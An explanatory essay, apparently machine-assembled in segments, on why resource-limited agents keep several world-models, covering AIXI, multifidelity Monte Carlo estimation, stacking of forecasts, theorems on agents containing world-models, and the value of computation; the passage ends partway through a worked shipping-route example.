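# Why bounded agents keep many world-models instead of one most accurate theory

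## World-models, their cost, and what AIXI assumes

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. A *world-model* is anything an agent can run or consult to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Street maps, equations, weather simulations, rules of thumb and trained neural networks are all world-models. Agents that cope well with the world tend to have many of them, and they keep using some that they know to be false. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, more than a century after Einstein's general relativity replaced it as the best account of gravity and motion. This is reasonable because running a model takes time and money, so accuracy is not the only merit that matters.

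Research communities use the term "world-model" in narrower and conflicting ways. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, reports that computer-vision researchers often mean a generator of video or 3D scenes, while in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) the term means a learned rule that predicts the environment's next state from its present state and an action. The survey judges a world-model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible, which is also the right standard for an agent with a deadline. A world-model doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an approximate next-state rule can be reconstructed from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, and that the reconstruction gets more accurate as the agent comes closer to optimal or manages longer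 sequences of goals.

### A driver with two models

Before driving across a city to catch a train, a woman compares two routes using a mental map of junctions, distances and likely traffic, in which the car is a dot. Ten minutes later, in a bend, she relies on a different model, a feel for how far the car will turn if she moves the wheel a given amount. This model predicts perhaps a second ahead and doesn't include the station. Chu and colleagues describe artificial systems that work the same way. One system makes fast one-step predictions for motor control and runs a longer simulation when it has to compare plans.

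Neither of the driver's models is the most accurate one available. An engineer could simulate the rubber of the tyres, the suspension and the airflow over the bodywork. *Fidelity* is how closely a model's outputs match those of the most accurate model available, and the engineer's simulation has higher fidelity than the driver's feel for the wheel. But if the simulation needs an hour to work out one second of motion, the car will have left the road before the answer arrives. The driver is a *bounded agent*, which means that her time, memory and computation are limited, and using them for one task leaves less for others. Low-fidelity models usually take less time and computation to run, but a model can be both crude and slow.

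Her two models also differ in *ontology*, the kinds of things and states that a model represents. One represents streets and minutes, while the other represents angles and grip. She keeps her aim of catching the train when she switches between them, as we would expect of a person. *Goal stability* is the persistence of what an agent pursues as it learns, changes models or modifies itself. It is much less clear whether artificial agents have it, and under what conditions.

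### From string theory to economics

Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, gives a reason to think the driver's trouble goes deeper than a slow computer. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, an essay on what an AI system would need to do scientific research, Dearnaley starts from the most fundamental theories and works up towards everyday scales, asking at each step what anyone can actually compute.

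String theory, or something like it, may or may not be the final theory of physics. As physicists now understand it, the theory permits many googols of ways for its extra dimensions to curl up (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), and it is generally hard to calculate what ordinary particle physics would look like under any one of them. The candidate for the deepest theory therefore yields almost no usable predictions. One level up, the Standard Model nominally covers everything below the energies of the largest particle colliders, except dark matter and dark energy. Predicting which atomic nuclei are stable takes a third model. Chemistry should follow from the quantum theory of electromagnetism, given a big enough quantum computer, but chemists generally don't make their predictions that way, and neither does AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Above chemistry,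 biochemistry, biology, psychology, ecology and economics each have their own models.

Suppose a finance minister wants to know by Friday whether a higher fuel duty will reduce traffic. Drivers, cars and petrol are all made of particles that obey the Standard Model, but the Standard Model is no help with this question. A rough estimate of how demand responds to price, fitted to past tax changes, is a far worse theory of the world, but it can give the minister an answer in an afternoon.

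The argument holds even if the same laws of nature apply at every level of description. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, holds that chemistry and biology follow the same underlying physics. In the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says nobody computes everything from that physics because computational resources are limited. For the same reason, engineers train fast approximations of slow simulations. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes such models predicting how molecules evolve, or how the synthesis of a material turns out, with a fraction of the resources needed for the full simulation or the experiment.

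### Ignorance, cost and regions of validity

Dearnaley's essay gives several reasons for having more than one model without distinguishing them. The distinction matters because what would make the extra models unnecessary depends on the reason for having them.

The most familiar reason to keep several models is not knowing which is true. The driver has heard a rumour that a bridge is closed, so she keeps two pictures of the city in mind, one with the bridge open and one with it closed, until she sees a sign. Models kept for this reason are *competing hypotheses*. Science depends on them because a researcher has to entertain conflicting accounts, find cheap and safe experiments to tell them apart, and shift belief as results come in. Once there is enough evidence, the agent needs only one of the models.

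The computation a model needs is a separate matter from its accuracy. The driver already knows that the engineer's tyre simulation is closer to the truth than her feel for the wheel, but she steers by feel in the bend because the simulation takes too long to run. Only faster computation, not more evidence, could change which one she uses.

A model also has a *region of validity*, the range of situations in which its predictions are good enough to use. Her feel for the wheel comes from dry roads. On ice it will mislead her, however quickly it runs, and she will need another model or a lot of caution. Dearnaley attributes these limits to ignorance of the laws, ignorance of the system's starting state, or calculations too long to carry out. Good scientific models tend to come with some guidance about where they stop working, often a known relation to a neighbouring model. That guidance can be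 wrong, so an agent may leave a region of validity without noticing. A single model that covered every situation would solve this problem if the agent had the resources to run it.

In practice, agents can keep a model for more than one reason. People keep Newton's mechanics because it takes little computation and is very accurate when speeds are far below that of light and gravity is weak, not because they consider it a competing hypothesis.

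### The AIXI formula

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent for which computation costs nothing. It is the natural comparison for a bounded agent because the cost of running a model has no place in its definition. AIXI lives through a fixed number of cycles, $m$. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and gets back an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing the action in one line:

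$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each $q$ is a program that represents an entire possible environment. Given AIXI's actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would come back. The last sum runs over every program whose output exactly matches a given sequence, which consists of what has already happened followed by one imagined future. AIXI learns only by permanently dropping from the sum any program that gets part of the past wrong.

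The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program $q$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. This weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. Shorter programs represent simpler environments, so AIXI gives simpler environments more credence before any evidence arrives.

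Ray Solomonoff had proposed this way of weighting predictions in the 1960s, for an observer who only watches and does not act. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string $x$ is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives an equivalent form,

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

in which $\nu$ ranges over all computable probability laws (and some slightly more general objects), $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the law assigns to $x$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for that law. Adding up programs and averaging over laws of nature come to the same thing. AIXI takes the standard equations for planning in a known environment and, as Hutter's longer introduction *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains, puts a version of this mixture where the known environment would stand.

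The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of AIXI's life. To its left, the formula alternates between choosing the best action ($\max$) and averaging over what the environment might send back ($\sum$, with the program weights supplying the probabilities). The two alternate because AIXI sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Similarly, a driver who will hear a traffic report at the next junction can wait until then to choose her exit, and she should allow for that when choosing her first road. Moving all the maximisations to the front would force AIXI to commit to its whole list of actions in advance.

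Written out in full, the alternation is a tree of every possible sequence of actions and responses. With only two actions and two possible responses per cycle, fifty cycles give $4^{50}$ branches, more than $10^{30}$, and each branch needs its own sum over infinitely many programs. No algorithm can compute that sum exactly. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a procedure can converge on its choices, but there is no general way to tell when it has done so. Hutter has also defined time-limited versions, but they are still far too slow to use.

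### A mixture of theories, none of them refuted

When AIXI acts, it takes into account all the theories that fit the data, rather than only the simplest one. Hutter credits the weighting by simplicity to Ockham and the hypothesis class to Epicurus, who taught that one should discard no explanation consistent with the evidence. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines AIXI as the best policy for a weighted combination of all the environments in its class. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term "world model" for the whole mixture, updated on what AIXI has observed.

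AIXI can act differently from an agent that trusts only its simplest theory. Suppose only two programs still fit the observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and one choice remains, between the motorway and a back road. The motorway earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, while the back road earns 0.9 under both. An agent that trusted only the shorter program would take the motorway. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so the motorway's average reward is 0.8, and AIXI takes the back road.

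AIXI keeps as many competing hypotheses as possible. According to Genewein and colleagues, other agents may do better in a particular environment, but none earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. This guarantee depends on the weights, which vary with the choice of reference machine $U$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that under a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may never converge on the best actions for the environment it is actually in.

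AIXI never needs a model that takes little computation but has already been refuted by the data. Newton's mechanics is such a model. Astronomers have known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's laws predict, so a purely Newtonian program would fail to print the observed positions and would drop out of AIXI's sum. A program could stay in the sum by adding a table of corrections to Newton's laws, but each correction makes the program longer, and each added bit halves its weight. AIXI loses nothing by dropping the Newtonian program, since it has unlimited computation to run the programs that remain. A bounded agent that dropped Newton's mechanics for the same reason would have to use general relativity even to calculate the load on a bridge, which would take far more computation.

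The weights also don't depend on running time. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that an environment with a short description can still take extensive computation to predict, and that AIXI maximises its expected reward without taking that computation into account. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but finding the best move in a given position may take an enormous search.

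Some writers conclude that AIXI is the wrong thing to study. *Against strong bayesianism* objects that an ideal reasoner of this type simulates every logically possible universe, which is hardly thinking at all, so analyzing it should not be expected to reveal much about how thinking works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, takes a middle position in *Embedded World-Models*. It holds that AIXI sheds light on one aspect of realistic agents, the rough updating of beliefs over a good-enough set of hypotheses, but that agents that are part of the world they reason about also face different problems. One is that they "must rely on models that fit within the modeled environment" (*Embedded Agency*, 2019), so their models have to leave out some of its detail.

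That leaves two questions about bounded agents. The first is how they should choose which model to run on a given problem, and how people and machines in fact choose. AIXI doesn't have to make this choice, but a bounded agent needs a *selector*, a process that makes it and that also takes time.

The second is about goals. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), Dearnaley recalls that alignment researchers once expected AI to "cling to its terminal goals with AIXI-like mathematical precision", and adds that developers are currently building nothing like AIXI. AIXI receives a numerical reward with each observation and tries to maximize the sum of those rewards, whichever programs remain consistent with its observations. A bounded agent may instead have a goal defined in terms of a model that it later replaces, which researchers call an ontological crisis. If such an agent also moves among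 many models, some of them false, how much of what is true of AIXI's goals is still true of its own?

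## Mathematical results: when several models beat the most accurate one

The driver in the bend steers by feel because the engineer's tyre simulation would take an hour. But even an agent that has time to run its most accurate model can do better by also running a faster, less accurate one. For the common task of estimating an average, mathematicians have worked out exactly when this happens and how much the agent gains.

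### A few expensive runs and many cheap ones

Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a metal plate will sag on average, when thickness, load and damage vary from plate to plate. The usual approach, the *Monte Carlo method*, is to draw plates at random, simulate each one, and average the results. The answer depends partly on which plates were drawn. Its *variance*, the expected squared distance from the true average, is $\sigma^2/m$ after $m$ runs, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the sag varies between plates. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs, which can take too long if each run is slow.

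Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, show how to spend part of the budget on cheaper models. In the simplest case there is one expensive model $f$ and one cheap model $g$. The engineer runs $f$ on $m$ plates, and runs $g$ on those same plates and on many more, $M$ in all. The estimate is

$$\hat s=\bar f_m+\alpha\,(\bar g_M-\bar g_m),$$

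where a bar means an average over the number of runs in the subscript, and $\alpha$ is a weight.

Suppose 83 runs of the slow model give an average sag of 5.2 mm. The fast model averages 6.1 mm on the same 83 plates but 6.0 mm over 1,711 plates, so by chance the 83 plates sag slightly more than usual. The engineer multiplies the 0.1 mm difference by a weight of 0.9 and subtracts the result from 5.2 mm, which gives 5.11 mm. The fast model's readings are nearly a millimetre too high, but the same error is in both of its averages and cancels in the difference.

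That cancellation makes the estimate *unbiased*. The fast model's two averages have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average. The estimate therefore centres on the slow model's true average, however bad the fast model is and even though the slow model is run only a few times.

How much the cheap runs help depends on two numbers. One is the correlation $r$ between the models' outputs, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no such relation. The other is $c$, the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of the cost of an expensive one. With the best weight, which is $r$ times the ratio of the two models' standard deviations, the variance is

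$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-r^2}{m}+\frac{r^2}{M}\right).$$

The cheap model tracks a share $r^2$ of the variation between plates, and cheap runs can average that share away. Only expensive runs reduce the rest. If the budget would pay for $B$ expensive runs and nothing else, then $m+cM=B$, and the variance is lowest when the engineer makes

$$\frac{M}{m}=\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{c\,(1-r^2)}}$$

cheap runs for every expensive one. At that optimum, the variance is

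$$\left(\sqrt{1-r^2}+\sqrt{c\,r^2}\right)^2$$

times what the same money would have bought with expensive runs alone.

Consider an engineer with enough computation for 100 runs of the most accurate model, and a simpler model whose output has a correlation of 0.9 with it and which takes a hundredth of the computation per run. The best split is about 83 runs of the accurate model and 1,711 of the simpler one. This reduces the variance of the estimate to about 28% of what 100 accurate runs would give. Matching that with the accurate model alone would take about 360 runs.

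A cheap model can also be a waste of money. With a correlation of 0.3 and a cost of one tenth, the formula gives slightly fewer cheap runs than expensive ones, which the method doesn't allow, since the cheap model has to cover the same plates and more. If the engineer makes equal numbers of each, the budget pays for 91 pairs, the correction is always zero, and the variance is 10% higher than if she had ignored the cheap model. The formula also gives the highest price worth paying at each correlation:

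| Correlation $r$ | Variance at equal cost, if a cheap run costs 1% of an expensive one | The cheap model pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 2.4% of an expensive run |
| 0.5 | 84% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 6% | 75% |

Correlation differs from fidelity. A model whose every output is 10 mm too high has poor fidelity, but it correlates perfectly with the slow, accurate model, which makes it ideal for this purpose. Peherstorfer and colleagues make no assumption about how far the fast model's individual outputs are from the slow model's. An agent choosing which false models to keep can therefore benefit from one that is wrong in every case, provided that its errors don't vary much from case to case.

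### What the method saves in practice

The plate is a real test case from the same paper. One run of the full simulation took 0.41 seconds, and a simplified version of its equations took 5 milliseconds. Straight-line interpolation between entries in a table of earlier results took 22 microseconds. Combining all three reached a given accuracy up to ten thousand times faster than the full simulation alone, and up to a hundred times faster than the simplified equations alone. More than 99% of the runs in the combination used the table, and about one in 740,000 used the full simulation. The table alone settled on a wrong answer that more runs did not correct.

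These speed-ups are unusually large because the fast models were unusually good, with correlations above 0.99. Building them also took many runs of the full simulation, 1,000 for the simplified equations and 256 for the table. An engineer who needed only one rough estimate would have done better to run the full simulation a few hundred times. In another test, on a formula for the strength of a short column, a fast model with a correlation of about 0.72 saved no computation when each run took a tenth as much as a run of the slow model, but did when each run took a hundred-thousandth as much.

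A model's contribution depends on what it adds to the others, so the best collection of models was not simply the most accurate ones. A crude model of a different kind can help more than another accurate one. For the plate, Peherstorfer and colleagues had six models, and using all six was only slightly better than using three.

Before dividing the budget, the engineer estimates the correlations from a small batch of pilot runs. For the plate, it made little difference whether the batch had 10 runs or 1,000. The number of steps needed to check every subset of the models doubles with each extra model, but people rarely have more than ten to choose from. The selector here is a short calculation, done once, that takes far less computing than the simulations.

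The advantage of using several models grows as the agent demands more accuracy. Peherstorfer, Gunzburger and Willcox, in *Convergence analysis of multifidelity Monte Carlo estimation*, study a series of ever finer simulations, each more accurate but slower to run. An agent that uses only the finest level needs both more runs and more computing time per run as it demands more accuracy. Under the paper's conditions, if the agent spreads its runs over the whole series, computing time grows only in proportion to the reduction in expected squared error. For example, suppose that each refinement halves the error and doubles the computing time of a run. Cutting the expected squared error by a factor of 100 then takes 1,000 times as much computing time with the finest level alone, but only 100 times as much with the series. The main condition is that neighbouring levels come to agree with each other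 faster than the computing time per run rises; otherwise, the advantage shrinks.

### Adaptation, fusion and filtering

Models that take little compute are useful for more than averaging. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*, by Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, covers methods for any task that requires running a model many times, such as searching for the best design or inferring causes from measurements. It sorts the methods by how they divide the work among models.

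*Adaptation* uses results from the slow, accurate model to improve the fast, rough one during the search. A designer looking for the best wing shape might simulate ten shapes in full and fit a quick curve through the results. The designer then uses the curve to choose an eleventh shape, simulates it in full, and refits the curve with the new result. The curve becomes accurate near the shapes the search focuses on and stays crude elsewhere.

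*Fusion* combines the outputs of both models into one answer. The corrected average for the plate is an example.

In *filtering*, the results of a fast, rough model determine when to run a slower, more accurate one. The designer might do a rough calculation for a thousand shapes and fully simulate only the twenty that look promising. The rough calculation can rule out the best shape before it is simulated. According to the survey, one task of a multifidelity method is therefore to guarantee the accuracy that the slower model would have given alone.

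All the methods in the survey keep using the slow original model. The older practice was to build a fast substitute and then stop using the original, which is faster still but typically leaves the error in the final result unknown. An agent that still runs the slow model occasionally gives up some speed in exchange for a guarantee about that error.

In the survey, a "high-fidelity" model is one accurate enough for the task, rather than the best theory anyone has. In its example, the models of turbulent air range from a simulation that follows every eddy, through one that leaves out the small eddies, to one that averages the flow over time. None of them includes atoms. The mathematics would be the same if an engineer used Newton's mechanics as the model that needs more computation and a rule of thumb as the one that needs less.

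These methods bring their benefit over many runs, but the driver in the bend needs one prediction now. For a single question, the agent has to decide whether the better model's answer is worth waiting for, which depends on the value of computation.

### When every model is wrong

The plate engineer treats the full simulation as the truth. If the simulation is wrong about how steel bends, the combined estimate will be wrong in the same way. In many fields nobody has a model accurate enough to treat as the truth, and the agent has to use several models that are all false to some degree.

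The usual way to combine models is *Bayesian model averaging*. Each model starts with a weight, which the agent multiplies by the probability the model gave to each thing that happened. AIXI does this with its programs. The method works well if one of the models is true, because that model's share of the total weight grows towards 1. If none is true, most of the weight usually still goes to the single model whose probabilities have come closest on average.

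Imagine a bus that is late on half of all mornings, at random. A passenger has two models of it: one gives a 70% chance of lateness every day and the other gives 20%. After 100 mornings, 50 of them late, the odds in favour of the 70% model are

$$\left(\frac{0.7\times0.3}{0.2\times0.8}\right)^{50}\approx 800{,}000\text{ to }1.$$

From then on the passenger will in effect predict 70% every day, and more evidence will only make her more certain. She has correctly worked out which of the two models is closer, but the method assumes that one of them produced all the data, and neither did.

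*Stacking* drops that assumption. Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, propose it for cases where the true process isn't on the list. The agent looks for the weights $w_k$, none negative and adding up to 1, with which the *combined* forecast would have done best on past cases:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i).$$

Here $p_k(y_i)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the outcome $y_i$ after the agent has fitted the model without that case, so memorising the answer can't improve a model's score. For the bus, the best weights are 0.6 on the 70% model and 0.4 on the 20% model. The combined forecast is $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.2=0.5$, which is the true probability, although both models are wrong.

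Stacking can only produce forecasts that lie between those of its models. If the bus were late on 90% of mornings, stacking could do no better than put all the weight on the 70% model, as Bayesian averaging eventually would. It also needs enough past cases to fit the weights, and those weights may be bad if conditions change. Stacking adds nothing when one of the models is true and there is plenty of data. AIXI doesn't need stacking because its list already contains every computable environment, including a bus that is late half the time. Stacking can help a bounded agent because its short list of models seldom includes the true one.

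The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity. Suppose two forecasts of the bus's arrival time are both right on average, with independent errors whose variances are 1 and 1.5. The best weighted average puts 60% on the better forecast and 40% on the worse one. Its variance is $0.6^2\times1+0.4^2\times1.5=0.6$, which is 40% lower than the better forecast's.

That gain assumes the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the best combination has a variance of 0.88, and at a correlation of about 0.82 the gain disappears. In the plate example, a high correlation between the models made the faster one useful, because it could stand in for a model the engineer trusted. In the bus example there is no trusted model, and combining the forecasts helps because they go wrong on different days. An agent that collects ten models from the same source, with the same blind spots, gains much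 less than it would from ten models with independent errors.

Combining forecasts also saves no computation, since the agent has to run every model with nonzero weight. Combining forecasts is a reason to keep several models even when they all take the same amount of computation to run.

### Competent agents and accurate models

The mathematical results so far favour keeping a variety of models, but they don't imply that an agent can manage with crude ones alone. Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* that a capable agent's choices reveal a model of its environment, which limits how far such an agent can rely on crude models.

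The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in and has at least two actions. The probability $P$ of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Each goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in a sequence is the goal's *depth*.

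An agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have. With $\delta=0.1$, its chance is at least 90% of the best possible. The only other requirement is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, so it doesn't matter how it works inside or how it was trained.

The proof is a procedure for recovering the agent's model from its choices. Suppose that a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on some fraction of pushes. An observer gives the robot the goal of pushing it 100 times and correctly betting, with its first action, on whether the door will open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, a good robot will bet on "more than 50" when $r$ is 50, and on "at most 90" when $r$ is 90. The observer raises $r$ one step at a time to find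 where the robot switches bets. The switch will be near 70, so the observer can estimate that the door opens on about 70% of pushes. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly near the switching point, where the two bets are about equally likely to succeed, and this makes the estimate less precise.

Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

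$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, competence at goals of depth 101 guarantees an error below 0.075. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 requires competence at goals with about 5,600 subgoals. For a rare transition that happens once in a thousand tries, depth 101 allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard and have little idea how often such events occur.

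A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that care only about the next step. Nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Accurate models become necessary only when the agent has to carry out many steps in sequence.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The test is too small to show that the method would work on a large system, but it suggests that the result can hold under some violations of its assumptions.

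### Extensions in 2026

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent allowed to be only half as good as the best could toss a coin between the two bets every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, the paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

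The same paper also covers agents that can't see the true state. Their goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. In the proof, the best strategy after the first choice is to act at random until the goal is met, which works because there is no deadline. Cifuentes remarks that a penalty for taking time might make this version of the theorem false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces competence at every goal with competence on average, and handles hidden states by testing the agent with bets about what it will observe. This leads to the narrower conclusion that an agent must distinguish only the situations its tasks require it to distinguish. When the tasks fall into separate families, the agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that matter within each family, though it can confuse more situations in a family that seldom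 comes up. Nayebi describes this as modularity, but the result concerns the information in memory, which a single large model could hold as well as a set of small ones could.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent acts only on the present state and the goal, and is even slightly worse than optimal, then for any margin, some goal is long enough to make it fail by that much. Small flaws compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 500 repetitions does less than 1% as well as possible on the whole sequence.

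Their alternative is to guarantee accuracy one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, then its choices determine that probability with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

With $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=100$, this bound is about 0.037, half the original. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent's model can be completely wrong about things its plans don't involve, and that agents often succeed despite such errors. Their basic algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so it is better as evidence about what competent agents must know than as a practical way to inspect one.

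### Room for cheaper models

An agent that satisfies the theorem can also keep models that take less computation. *General agents contain world models* explicitly states that recovering an accurate model from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem on causal models leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. Finding out would mean examining the agent's internals, as researchers do when they probe trained networks.

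The accurate model also does not have to be the most accurate theory available, because whoever applies the theorem chooses what counts as a state. If the states are street corners, a competent driver must know how likely she is to get from one corner to the next, which she can know without any physics. She would need general relativity only if her goals depended on differences that Newton's mechanics gets wrong.

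An agent might satisfy the theorem even with no accurate model in its collection. Suppose we offer the bus passenger who has stacked her two models bets on how many of the next 100 mornings the bus will be late. If she uses the combined figure of 50% for each morning, she will switch from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ is about 50. An observer would conclude that she has an accurate model of the bus, and in a sense she does, but it consists of two false models and a pair of weights. She can't bet well if her models and weights together give the wrong figure. Models that take little computation can be accurate in combination, and they can save time on questions where accuracy isn't needed, but they can't replace accuracy in long plans that depend on it.

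The theorem also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. It compares agents by how often they succeed, so an agent that computes for a year before each step counts the same as one that answers at once, if both succeed equally often. When computation is limited, leaving things out of a model becomes an advantage. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, study *partial models*, which make predictions only for some states and actions. They prove that an agent able to carry out a set of basic instructions, such as picking up a block, must have a predictive model of at least the actions involved. They then use the partial model to speed up planning. A robot that considers 20 actions at each of six steps has 64 million sequences to search, but only 4,096 if it considers just the four actions at each step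 that have any chance of working.

In simulated tasks with a robot arm at a table, a language model picked out the workable actions and predicted their results. This partial model needed less search than a full one and earned more reward, but such a model can fail when its list of workable actions is wrong. When Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner a perfect simulator but an inaccurate list, it failed badly at stacking three blocks, because with little time to search it never tried the moves it needed. Their remedy is to keep the full model as well. With a little extra computation, the agent retains most of the possible speed-up and can still find actions that the partial model left out.

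## Decision theory: which model to run, and when to stop

An agent that keeps both a full model and a partial one, as the robot arm does, has to choose which to run. In decision theory, this choice is itself a decision, with its own benefits and drawbacks.

### From "good enough" to the value of computation

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people lack the time and computing power to find the best option, so it makes sense for them to *satisfice*, or search only until they find one that is good enough. For example, a seller who wants at least £4,000 for a car takes the first offer that meets that figure and stops looking. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon added that a decision maker can satisfice either by finding the best plan for a simplified world, as when planning with a low-fidelity model, or by finding an acceptable plan for a more realistic one.

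Simon's rule leaves open how the seller should reach £4,000. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard. In 1968 he suggested that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much examining them is likely to improve its move. He later used the name "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberating. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces a similar 1968 proposal to the theory of information value. An agent that spends time on a computation is like a buyer who pays a mechanic to inspect a used car.

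Horvitz (2013) applied the idea to models that need different amounts of computation in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper from 1987. His example is an automated system in an intensive-care unit deciding on an expensive treatment while the patient gasps for breath. More computation gives a more precise probability that the patient has the condition, but every answer loses value as the patient waits. Suppose a careful method gives an answer worth 100 after ten minutes, and a rough method gives one worth 60 after one minute. If each minute of delay takes 2% off the remaining value, the careful answer ends up worth 82 and the rough one 59. If the patient's oxygen drops and each minute takes off 20%, the careful answer is worth 11 and the rough one 48. The rough method is now the better choice, although neither method's accuracy has changed.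 Horvitz suggested storing several models of the same problem at different levels of abstraction and using more abstract ones as time runs short. In an emergency, the system could fall back on a ready-made rule.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed these ideas into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to carry out. Let $b$ stand for the agent's present beliefs and $b'$ for its beliefs after a computation $c$. If the agent will act straight after the computation, the *value of computation* is

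$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where $U(a)$ is the utility of action $a$. The formula takes the value of the best action after thinking, averaged over everything the computation might reveal, and subtracts the value of the best action now and the cost of the thinking. If no possible result would change the agent's choice, the computation is worth less than nothing, however accurate it is.

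The agent can often keep computing after the first result, so the full definition in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) includes the improvement and the cost from the whole sequence of computations that follows. The agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

### Choosing between an accurate model and a rough one

A shipping company can send a cargo by its usual route, A, which is worth 10, or by a new route, B. Route B is worth 15 if the currents are favourable, which has a probability of 0.3, and 6 if they aren't. The company has all the measurements it needs but must run a model to find out what they imply. An accurate model costs 1.2 and reveals B's value. A rough model costs 0.1 and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the currents are favourable.

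If the company runs no model, it should choose A, which is worth 10, because B is worth only $0.3\times15+0.7\times6=8.7$ on average. With the accurate model, it takes B when B is good and A otherwise, which is worth $0.3\times15+0.7\times10=11.5$ on average. This is 1.5 more than choosing A without a model, and the company gains 0.30 after paying for the model.

The rough model classifies B as good in 38% of cases, correctly in 24% and wrongly in 14%. This result raises the probability that B is good from 0.3 to 0.63 and makes B worth 11.7 on average, so the company should take it. Choosing B gains 5 in the 24% of cases where the model is right and loses 4 in the 14% where it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.64 across all cases. Subtracting the model's cost leaves 0.54, so the rough model is the better choice if the company can run only one.

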